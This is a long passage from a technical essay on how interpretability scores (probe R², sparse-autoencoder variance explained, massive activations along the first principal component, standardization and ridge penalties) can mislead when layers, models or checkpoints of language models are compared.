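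Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, probes for a model's errors. The raw target is the loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A probe could predict this loss just by detecting the model's low confidence, which is already visible in its output. Carmichael therefore uses a regression to predict loss from the model's confidence and the length of its activation vector, then trains the probe to predict whether each token's loss is above or below the regression's prediction. The probe's score is its rank correlation with the loss, adjusted for the same two variables.

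In the small model GPT-2, the adjustment lowers the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removes an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Two models with a raw correlation of 0.50 could therefore have adjusted correlations anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28, so raw scores are a poor guide to which model's activations add more to its output.

Carmichael rebuilds the labels for every model, layer and checkpoint. Roughly half the tokens fall on each side of the prediction, so the variance of the labels hardly changes, and a rank correlation ignores the scale of the loss. This avoids the problem of a changing range, but the target still changes. Even two layers of one model can have slightly different labels, because the length of the activation vector differs between layers. This probably matters little in GPT-2, since adjusting for length left the correlation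 at 0.289.

A change in the target may matter more across checkpoints. At step 256, two Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters have similar probe correlations, 0.315 and 0.297. By the end of training the smaller model has 0.246 and the larger one 0.106, even though the larger one predicts text better. Carmichael concludes that training erased a signal in the larger model. Nonlinear probes and probes on other layers did not recover it, so a badly chosen probe is an unlikely explanation. But the tokens with unexpectedly high loss at step 256 are not the same ones as at step 143,000, and the later ones may be harder to predict from any activations. Researchers could test this by using the labels from one checkpoint to probe the others. Carmichael's scores are appropriate for choosing a model to monitor, which requires knowing about that model's own errors, but they are weaker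 evidence that a representation has deteriorated.

Another such target is the model's future activations. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict a model's last-layer activations several tokens ahead. They divided every error by the largest one in the experiment, which doesn't adjust for how much the activations vary at each distance. The errors were similar at all distances, and the researchers found the results inconclusive.

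They also argue that a probe's performance can depend more on how much the target varies than on how much information it shares with the input. In their example, $X$ is uniform between 0 and 10. The first target is always 0, and the second equals $X$ half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads $X$ predicts the first target perfectly and makes large errors on the second, although only the second shares any information with $X$.

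This is a good objection to comparing raw errors, but R² behaves differently. The constant target has no variance, so its R² is 0/0, which is undefined. For the other target, the best prediction from $X$ is $X/2$. If $X$ is continuous, that prediction has a variance of 2.08 and the target has a variance of 10.42, so R² is 0.2. (Their figure of 1.66 bits for the shared information is correct for ten equally likely nonzero values. For a continuous $X$ it would be infinite.)

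In a second example, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues change the target's units. When the target is multiplied by $a$, predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, which equals R² times the target's variance for linear probes, grows by a factor of $a^2$. R² stays at 1/2 because the signal and the noise grow by the same factor. Narrowing the target's range shrinks only the signal, so R² falls. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer mutual information, which is also unaffected by units but still depends on the range. In the latitude example with normally distributed values, mutual information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+vs)$, which falls from about 1.7 bits for the wide sample to 0.06 bits for the narrow one.

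### Reporting the error in the target's own units

When two samples differ in range, researchers should follow Achen's advice and report the typical error, here the square root of the mean squared error, in the target's own units. How to read that error depends on whether they used one probe for both samples or fitted a new one for each. The table continues the latitude example, with both samples centered on the same latitude.

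| | Wide sample | Narrow sample, same probe | Narrow sample, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of latitude | 10° | 1° | 1° |
| R² | 0.90 | −8.0 | 0.08 |
| Typical error | 3.2° | 3.0° | 0.96° |

The original probe has almost the same error on both samples, which accurately reflects that the layer's noise is the same everywhere. Its R² of −8.0 is also correct, but could be misread as a sign that the layer had failed.

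The new probe has a much smaller error, although the activations are no more precise. It does well because it always guesses close to the average of the narrow sample, and the average alone is typically wrong by only 1 degree. Its weight on $z$ is 0.08, compared with 0.90 for the original probe. (Oh and colleagues note that regression coefficients are unaffected by direct selection on the predictor, but here the selection acted on the target.)

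Researchers who fit a separate probe to each sample should therefore report the target's standard deviation next to the error. A reader can use the two to calculate R², and also the precision:

$$s = \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}} - \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

This gives 0.09 both for the wide sample and for the new probe on the narrow sample. With the guessed standard deviations for Gurnee and Tegmark's lists, it is about 0.026 for the world and 56 for New York. By this measure, the New York probe locates places about 2,000 times more precisely than the world probe, even though its R² is much lower. Part of that precision comes from the names.

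Absolute error works best when the unit means the same thing for every model, as years, degrees and probabilities do. Confidence is a probability, so researchers can compare errors in predicting it across checkpoints. Activations have no such unit. To compare how far ahead two models' activations carry information, researchers could instead use them to predict something outside both models, such as the words that follow in a fixed text.

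## Comparing how well activations are reconstructed at different layers

Researchers need a reconstruction score to measure how completely a method captures the activations themselves, because predicting latitude or the next words of a text doesn't show this. The score's denominator is each layer's own variance, so two layers can get different scores from equally good reconstructions.

Activations change a great deal with depth. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found that the average length of an activation vector in Google's Gemma-2-27B grows from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. Growth by the same factor in every direction would leave the variance-explained score unchanged, but in many models one direction grows far more than the rest.

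### Massive activations

Language models produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a few entries of the activation vector at a few positions in the text, often the first token. Earlier work summarized by Delisle and Tan found that these values can be mostly independent of the input. The values make other tokens attend to the token where they occur.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few tokens with massive activations can contribute most of it. If 99 tokens lie at distance 1 from the mean and one lies at distance 100, that one token accounts for 99% of the variance. The first principal component (PC1) then points mainly toward the massive activations.

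Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text per model. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer had activations and could use at most 64 features per token. They repeated the training from different random starting points to see which results recurred.

They then split each score into two parts. Any reconstruction error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of those parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then

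$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where content FVU is the unexplained fraction of all the variance outside PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, and errors along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The formula therefore reduces to $\text{FVU} \approx (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$, which was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models they checked. Five of them are here:

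| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen model has the best score in the table but the worst reconstruction of everything outside PC1. Its content FVU is about 890 times its total FVU.

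### One quality of reconstruction, many scores

PC1's share also varies within a model. Delisle and Tan measured it at every layer of Pythia-160M and in three untrained copies with random weights. The last column below shows the calculated score that each layer of the trained model would get if an SAE always rebuilt PC1 exactly and missed 30% of the content variance.

| Layer | PC1's share, trained | PC1's share, untrained | Score if content FVU is 0.30 |
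|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5% | 4–5% | 72% |
| 1 | 21% | 4–5% | 76% |
| 2 | 59% | 4–5% | 88% |
| 3 | 93% | 4–5% | 98% |
| 6 | 92% | 4% | 98% |
| 9 | 78% | 4–5% | 93% |
| 10 | 45% | 4–5% | 84% |
| 11 | 64% | 4% | 89% |
| After final normalization | 6% | 4% | 72% |

The SAE reconstructs the variance outside PC1 equally well at every layer, but a plot of the last column would rise steeply, stay high through the middle of the network and fall toward the end. A reader could mistake this shape for evidence that the model's activations are simplest in the middle layers. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, PC1's share is 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23. With content FVU again fixed at 0.30, the scores would be 98% and 73%.

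A large PC1 share also makes real differences look small. If $w$ is 0.93 and an SAE halves its content FVU from 0.30 to 0.15, the score rises only from 97.9% to 99.0%.

Sainsbury and colleagues may be right that layer 6 of their medical-records model was the hardest to reconstruct, but a layer can also score lowest because it has the smallest dominant direction.

Comparisons between checkpoints have the same problem. PC1 accounts for 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer of the untrained copies and 93% at layer 3 of the trained model, so its share must have grown during training. If content FVU stayed at 0.30, the score at layer 3 would still climb from 71% to 98%. A researcher who trained an SAE at each checkpoint could easily take this as evidence that the model was learning features an SAE can capture. Delisle and Tan measured Pythia-160M only before and after training, so their results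 don't show when the growth happens or whether it is gradual.

Even one SAE at one layer can get very different scores on different lengths of text. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M:

| Length of each piece of text | PC1's share | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 88% | 97.6% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 67% | 93.7% | 18.9% |
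| 2,049 tokens | 33% | 88.1% | 17.8% |

The likely reason is that massive activations occur only a few times per piece, so shorter pieces contain more of them per token. The score falls by almost ten points from the top row to the bottom, while reconstruction outside PC1 improves slightly.

### Features spent on PC1

PC1 also makes the reconstruction itself worse. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs pointed partly along PC1. One feature pointing exactly along PC1 would be enough, but so would two or more features whose components perpendicular to PC1 cancel out. These SAEs limit how many features are active but not how strongly, so nothing in their training favors using a single feature.

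Each training run therefore ends up with a different group. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan listed the 50 features whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. Only 5.5% of them had a close match in another run, compared with 46.6% of all features. In a separate experiment, adding a penalty on the strength of the features raised the share of the top 50 with a close match from 6.4% to 94.9%, but changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. So we can learn almost nothing from the reconstruction score about whether the most important features would reappear in another run.

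Comparisons of feature stability between layers have the same weakness. In Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top 50 features recurred at layer 12 and 96% at layer 23, which suggests that the last layer has much better-defined features. Once Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, the figure was 92% at both layers. (At layer 3 it rose from 14% to only 68%, so not every difference disappeared.)

### Four remedies

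As a remedy, Delisle and Tan recommend bypassing PC1. They subtract each activation vector's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output before the model uses it.

They also tried three common kinds of preprocessing. Norm filtering drops tokens with extreme activations from the training data. Normalization rescales every token's vector to the same length. Whitening rescales the principal components so that their variances are nearly equal. In each case, they converted the reconstructions back to the original scale before measuring the error. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

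| Method | Total FVU | Content FVU | Model's loss when run on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.00040 | 0.32 | 2.50 |
| Bypass | 0.00025 | 0.20 | 2.47 |
| Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.20 | 2.46 |
| Normalization | 0.00059 | 0.47 | 2.66 |
| Norm filtering | 0.32 | 253 | 2.87 |

The bypass SAE in this table used 63 features plus the PC1 component, to give 64 numbers per token. Whitening has more than twice the total FVU of the standard SAE, but its content error is 39% lower and its loss is also lower. Content FVU is therefore the better guide here to how well the model runs on the reconstruction. This was not the case in GPT-2, where whitening slightly reduced the content error, from 0.137 to 0.134, but the loss rose from 4.11 to 4.14.

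The very large errors in the last row come from testing an SAE on extreme tokens that were excluded from its training data. Filtering the test data as well avoids these errors, but doesn't always remove the dominant direction. Dropping the first token of each text reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### SAEs that companies have released

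Delisle and Tan also checked publicly released SAEs, because many researchers use them. The confound was small in most of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Llama Scope and Google's Gemma Scope, where content FVU was typically 2% to 5% above total FVU. It was larger in Gemma Scope 2, where content FVU was typically about twice total FVU.

The typical figures conceal a few layers where it matters a lot. These are comparable SAEs from Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, each with about 16,000 features:

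| Model | Layer | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22 | 0.200 | 0.273 |

In Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 has the lowest total FVU of the three layers but the highest content FVU, even though its SAE used slightly more features per token than the others (127, compared with 114 and 122). In Gemma-3-1B, layers 13 and 22 have equal error outside PC1, although layer 13 seems much easier to reconstruct when PC1 is included. Layer 7 has the lowest error by either measure.

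Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations when they trained their SAEs but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried excluding tokens whose activation vectors were more than five times the median length, which removed about 0.8% of tokens. For the SAEs with 50 active features on Qwen3-8B, total FVU changed as follows:

| Layer | All tokens | Without extreme tokens |
|---|---|---|
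| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Layer 7 goes from the worst score to the best. With a cutoff of 20 times the median, the results for layers 7 and 18 are identical, but no token at layer 30 is extreme enough to exclude, so that layer's FVU stays at 0.07. Layer comparisons on filtered data are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the cutoff and how many tokens it removed at each layer.

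### Two formulas for FVU

Researchers also disagree about how to calculate FVU. Delisle and Tan divide the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean. Versions of SAELens and SAEBench, two software packages for working with SAEs, have instead calculated a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios:

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

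Take two tokens and measure their distances from the mean of a large dataset:

| Token | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Massive | 990 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The ratio of averages is 12.9/1,000 = 0.013, so by this formula the reconstruction explains 98.7% of the variance. The average of ratios is (0.30 + 0.01)/2 = 0.155, so by this formula the same reconstruction explains 84.5%. The scores differ because the ratio of averages weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, which gives the massive token 99% of the weight, while the average of ratios weights both tokens equally.

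Weighting tokens equally to counter massive activations causes a different problem, because a token with a small squared distance can dominate the average. If a third token has a squared distance of only 0.1 and a squared error of 3, its ratio is 30, and the average of ratios jumps to about 10. The ratio of averages rises only from 0.013 to 0.016. The average of ratios also isn't a fraction of any variance, so the split into PC1 and content doesn't apply to it.

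Both formulas may give the same ranking of SAEs at one layer. They are less likely to do so across layers, because the gap between the formulas depends on how unequal the tokens are, which changes with depth. No fixed factor would convert one paper's FVU into another's.

### Content FVU still has a changing denominator

Even with PC1 removed, each layer is still compared with its own remaining variance, which may be easy or hard to compress. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan kept the 64 principal components after PC1. This left 54% of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 34% in Pythia-70M. The SAEs left 14% and 12%, so the Pythia SAE has the slightly better score. But the GPT-2 SAE improved more on the baseline, removing 74% of its error compared with 65% for the Pythia SAE.

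Another simple predictor uses the average activation vector for each token, regardless of context, so "bank" gets the same vector in every sentence. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the total variance into variance between tokens and variance within tokens, which is the variation among different uses of the same token. The simple predictor explains exactly the between-token variance. In the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models they studied, this variance shrinks relative to the within-token variance in deeper layers.

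This baseline is a floor in Garg's sense. Unlike the floor for latitude, it changes from layer to layer, so adjusting for it can change how the layers rank. Suppose token identity explains 60% of the variance at an early layer and 30% at a late one, while SAEs explain 80% and 70%. The early layer has the higher score, but its SAE reduces the unexplained variance by only half relative to token identity, from 40% to 20%, while the late layer's SAE reduces it by 57%, from 70% to 30%.

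### Principal components of emotion vectors

Researchers also report the share of variance that one direction or feature accounts for, and the denominator of this share changes in the same way. Hollowell's study repeats work by Sofroniew and colleagues on how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran them through Gemma-2-27B, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the overall average. This gave 171 vectors at each of 46 layers. At layer 31, the first principal component of these vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and accounts for 26.7% of their variance. The figure for Claude is about 27%, which Hollowell considers one of the strongest quantitative agreements between the two studies.

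But in Gemma, the share is 43% at layer 10, about 27% from layer 27 to layer 34, and 42% at the last layer, so whether the models match depends on the depth. Hollowell picked layer 31 to match the depth that Sofroniew and colleagues had used in Claude, about two-thirds of the way through, and didn't search for a layer that agreed. Still, the comparison uses only one depth in Claude. When Hollowell used only Gemma's fixed token embeddings, before any layer had run, the share was already 23.1%. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the stories and the list of emotions, which were similar in both studies, rather than from anything the two networks compute.

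A larger share doesn't mean that a layer represents pleasantness better, either. In layers 12 to 21, the component's share averages 35% and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness averages 0.48. In layers 27 to 34, the average share falls to 27%, but the average correlation rises to 0.74.

### A measure that keeps 98% of the variance

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied measures of how similarly a model represents different languages. One measure keeps enough principal components to explain 98% of the variance, models each language as a cluster in the reduced space, and counts how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share a representation.

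In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM models, only two components were needed to capture 98% of the variance at the layer with the highest count, although the activations had 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language. In the layers with high counts, the probes did no better than chance on the components that the measure keeps, but they were 96% to 99% accurate on the discarded 2% of the variance. The languages were therefore still easy to tell apart in these layers, but only by using directions that the measure discards.

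This can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. Instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the smallest BLOOM model's score from 0.21 to 0.84, while the number of components at the highest-scoring layer fell from 20 to 2. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbors in the full space rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. Sharing therefore seems to have increased, but probably not fourfold.

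### Encoding probes

An encoding probe predicts activations from features that a person can name. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) applied one to the speech model wav2vec2, using features for acoustic measurements, speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and word meanings. They then removed one group at a time and measured how much the unexplained variance rose.

Within a layer, this puts the features on a common scale, which ordinary probes can't do. At their best layers, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the tasks differ in difficulty, so the two figures aren't comparable. The encoding probe showed that speech sounds account for more of the activations' variance than the speaker does. (Shen and colleagues advise caution even here, because a group with more features, or richer ones, has an advantage.)

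Comparisons across layers or models are less reliable. Shen and colleagues trained a version of wav2vec2 to recognize speakers. In its top layers, removing the speech sounds made almost no difference to the variance explained, while removing the speaker left nearly all the variance unexplained. They infer that these layers are "almost exclusively dedicated to encoding speaker identity". But ordinary probes still identified speech sounds there more accurately than the baseline.

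The denominator could explain part of this. Suppose speech sounds and speaker identity each contribute a variance of 10 at one layer, and at a later layer speech sounds still contribute 10 but speaker identity contributes 990. The share for speech sounds falls from 50% to 1%. In the real model, probes for speech sounds got worse in the last layers, so the network probably lost some of that information as well. The unexplained variance alone can't separate the two effects. Multiplying each share by the layer's total variance would help, although activations at different layers have no common unit.

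Comparing two shares of variance at the same layer is safer, because both have the same denominator. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared two directions in a 32-layer Llama model. The general direction separates true statements from false ones in general, while the polarity direction separates them with the sign reversed for statements that contain "not". At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more.

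An independent test supports this reversal. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. Probes from layers 4 to 10 got the negated statements almost perfectly backward, while probes from middle layers classified them well.

### Whether to remove PC1

One argument against excluding PC1 from a score is that models depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value with the average, the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Doing the same to a random direction hardly changed either loss. An SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 would produce activations that the model couldn't use, and total FVU penalizes that failure heavily.

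The model may need the PC1 value even if that value contains little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced the value with the average for the token's position, the loss of Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 2.60 and that of GPT-2 rose by only 0.004. Classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion were also about equally accurate with and without PC1.

The position-average replacement still raised Qwen's loss to 4.44, however, so Qwen's PC1 carries more than position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the R² of a linear probe for how unlikely the model found the next token fell from 0.55 on the full activations to 0.19 without PC1. Calling the rest of the variance "content" is therefore slightly misleading.

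Holmström and colleagues also caution against treating a dominant direction as a defect. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, in which two components accounted for 98% of the variance, were the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

The better score therefore depends on the question. Content FVU better measures how well an SAE captures what varies from one text to another. For someone who wants to run the model on the reconstruction, the model's loss is a more direct test than either FVU, and its unit is the same at every layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the loss was 3.25 with reconstructions at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. These losses depend on more than the accuracy of the SAEs, because the 20 layers after layer 3 can correct or amplify an error, while an error at layer 23, the last layer, goes almost directly into the output.

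Researchers who report total FVU could at least report $w$ for each layer, so that readers can estimate content FVU by dividing total FVU by $1-w$. This estimate is accurate only if the SAE reconstructs PC1 well. On unfiltered text at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the SAE reconstructs PC1 badly, and the estimate is about 350 while the measured content FVU is 178.

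## Whether standardizing activations makes layers comparable

Activations at different layers have no common unit, but standardizing them might provide one. Standardizing a variable means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 always means two standard deviations above the mean. Many researchers standardize activations before fitting a probe. Social scientists argued for years over whether standardizing variables makes regression results comparable.

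### The quarrel over standardized coefficients

King imagines a researcher who predicts how often people visit the doctor each year. The slopes are −1.5 for each apple a person eats per week, −0.25 for each orange, and 2 for each point on a ten-point scale of how beneficial the person thinks doctors are. Apples and oranges are comparable, because both are pieces of fruit and both cost money. Apples and opinions are not, so the researcher standardizes everything. With one input, the standardized coefficient is

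$$\beta = b\,\frac{s_x}{s_y},$$

where $b$ is the ordinary slope and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the input and the target. It is the number of standard deviations by which the target rises when the input rises by one of its own. King objects that standardizing adds no information, so it can't create a basis for comparison where there was none.

The formula also mixes the relationship with the spread of the sample. To show this, King built his small dataset of three points, to which he then adds a distant fourth:

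| | Three points | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of the input | 1.15 | 8.39 |
| Standard deviation of the target | 0.58 | 2.14 |
| Standardized coefficient | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The slope stays the same, but the standardized coefficient nearly doubles.

In a system of several equations, changing the spread of one variable can change every standardized coefficient. Williams (2015), in *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*, compares two invented populations with identical slopes and identical noise. They differ only in the standard deviation of one variable, which is 1 in the first population and 2 in the second. That variable's standardized effect on the next variable is 0.37 in the first population and 0.63 in the second, and every other standardized coefficient differs too. Kim and Mueller (1976), in *Standardized and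 Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis*, had already advised against using these coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations. In epidemiology, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) similarly objected to using them as measures of effect in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*.

Hargens (1976), in *A Note On Standardized Coefficients as Structural Parameters*, thought such criticisms usually rested on "specious reasoning". When a theory is about standardized quantities, the standardized coefficients are the ones to compare. Hargens wanted researchers to argue about which scale suits each variable. Kim and Ferree (1981), in *Standardization in Causal Analysis*, replied that standardized coefficients don't allow such a choice, because they rescale every variable by each group's own spread. Kim and Ferree preferred to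 standardize chosen variables explicitly and keep the ordinary slopes.

King thought this reply refuted most of the defence, but agreed with one part of it. A rise in the price of a basket of food from $10 to $11 matters more than a rise from $100 to $101, so economists use the inflation rate instead of the raw price index. Similarly, dividing by the standard deviation may be the natural choice for some psychological scales and attitude measures. King wanted researchers to justify it separately for each variable.

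Activations seem like a good case for Hargens's defence, since their original units mean nothing. But Baguley, a psychologist, warns in *When correlations go bad* that standardizing does not necessarily put variables on a common scale. After standardizing, a value of 1 is one standard deviation at both layer 5 and layer 20, but one standard deviation may affect the network much more at one layer than at the other. People who compare layers usually compare probe scores rather than probe weights, so they can work out algebraically whether rescaling affects those scores.

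### Probes without a penalty

Suppose that a probe predicts latitude as $30 + 2z$, where $z$ is an activation with a standard deviation of 5. Dividing $z$ by 5 gives a standardized activation $z'$, and the probe $30 + 10z'$ makes exactly the same predictions. The same is true for thousands of activations. Replace the activations $h$ with $Mh + c$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix. Then for any weights $w$ and intercept $b$,

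$$w^\top h + b = (M^{-\top} w)^\top (Mh + c) + b',$$

with $b' = b - w^\top M^{-1} c$. Every probe on the old activations therefore has a twin on the new ones that makes the same predictions. Ordinary least squares considers only the errors, so it chooses the twin of the probe it chose before, and R² is the same on training data and on new data. Standardizing, rotating and whitening are all changes of this kind, so none of them has any effect.

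(This assumes that the training data determine a single best probe. With fewer examples than activations, many probes fit equally well, and the one the software returns can depend on the scale.)

### Why a ridge probe depends on scale

Ridge regression also penalizes the squared size of the weights. The twin probe above has a weight of 10 instead of 2, so its penalty is 25 times as large, even though its predictions are identical.

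Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the ridge weight along each principal component. Write $\lambda$ for the variance of the activations along that component, $n$ for the number of training examples and $\alpha$ for the penalty. (The formula for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes used $\lambda$ for the penalty.) The weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\lambda + \alpha/n},$$

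where cov is the component's covariance with the target. Without a penalty, it would be $\mathrm{cov}/\lambda$. Dividing one by the other gives the shrinkage factor,

$$\frac{n\lambda}{n\lambda + \alpha}.$$

If $n\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the factor is 0.50, so the probe uses half of the best weight. If all the activations grow tenfold, their variance grows a hundredfold and the factor becomes 100/101, or 0.99. With a shrinkage factor of $f$, the probe loses a fraction $(1-f)^2$ of the variance that a component could explain. If the component could explain 80% of the variance in latitude, the probe would score about 0.60 before the change and 0.80 after it, although the activations contain the same information.

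A fixed penalty can therefore give layers with larger activations an advantage, and activations usually get larger with depth. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this growth in the seven language models it studied. In Hollowell's measurements of Gemma-2-27B, the average length of the activation vector grew about 46-fold from the first layer to the last. If every direction grew equally, the same penalty would be about 2,000 times weaker at the last layer than at the first. The advantage isn't guaranteed, because stronger shrinkage improves a probe that would otherwise fit noise.

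Multiplying all of a layer's activations by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $c^2$, so a researcher who tunes the penalty separately at each layer cancels out differences in overall scale. Dividing each activation by its own standard deviation does more than that, because it changes how strongly the probe shrinks one activation relative to another. Here are two uncorrelated activations, with 100 examples and a penalty of 100:

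| Standard deviation | Shrinkage factor, raw | Shrinkage factor, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The probe on raw activations barely uses the second activation, while the probe on standardized ones uses both equally. No single penalty on the raw activations would reproduce the right-hand column. The better choice depends on where the information is, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

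Emneby and colleagues probed layer 8 of Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. If the activations were whitened before a ridge fit, the penalty would shrink these components no more than the useful ones. But the components with the most variance weren't especially useful either. The first had a variance of 25,570, and the ridge probe made little use of it, relying instead on a direction with a variance of 3.83.

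Dropping the penalty would make the score independent of scale, but it can make the probe less accurate on new data. On this task, the unpenalized probe's squared error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The birth years had a variance of one, so the scores on new names were roughly 0.62 for the unpenalized probe and 0.72 for the ridge probe. The researchers had chosen the ridge penalty for its effect on the model's output, so another penalty might give a more accurate probe. In a toy transformer, the unpenalized probe was more accurate than the ridge probe even on new data.

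### Reconstruction scores

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by one number leaves its reconstruction score unchanged, and so does rotating them, which doesn't change any distances. (In both cases, the reconstruction has to change in the same way.) Rescaling each activation by a different amount generally does change the score. If activation $j$ has variance $v_j$ and its own reconstruction score is $R^2_j$, then

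$$R^2_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\sum_j v_j R^2_j}{\sum_j v_j}, \qquad R^2_{\text{standardized}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j R^2_j,$$

where $d$ is the number of activations. The raw score weights each activation by its variance, and the standardized score weights them all equally.

For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated activations with variances of 99 and 1, and a reconstruction might miss 1% of the variance of the first and 50% of the variance of the second. The raw score is 1 − 1.49/100 = 0.985, and the standardized score is (0.99 + 0.50)/2 = 0.745. The scores differ because standardizing changes the definition of an error, not because it reveals the true quality of the reconstruction. Missing a given fraction of the small activation's variance now counts 50 times as much as before.

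The new definition also depends on the axes. Turning the axes of this example by 45 degrees gives two new activations, each with a variance of 50. If the original errors were uncorrelated, each new activation has an error of 0.745, and the standardized score is 0.985 again. So two layers with the same cloud of points and equally good reconstructions could score 0.745 and 0.985, only because the high-variance direction lines up with one activation in the first layer and is spread over several in the second. Delisle and Tan whitened or normalized activations for sparse autoencoders, but avoided this problem by converting the reconstructions back to the original scale before scoring them.

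### Giving every example the same length

Another kind of normalization divides each activation vector by its own length. The divisor differs from example to example, so this isn't a linear change and could affect any of the scores. A reasonable argument for it is that many language models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it, which arguably makes the normalized scale the meaningful one in Hargens's sense.

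Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on raw vectors, on unit-length vectors and on the lengths alone. Their labels covered truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, sentiment. In the Llama and Qwen models, unit-length probes were within 0.6 percentage points of raw ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lengths at the layer they used for steering had a standard deviation of only 6% to 9% of their mean. Dividing by length was therefore almost the same as dividing by a constant. In Gemma-2-9B the figure was 53%, so its results are more informative:

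| Dataset | Raw | Unit length | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
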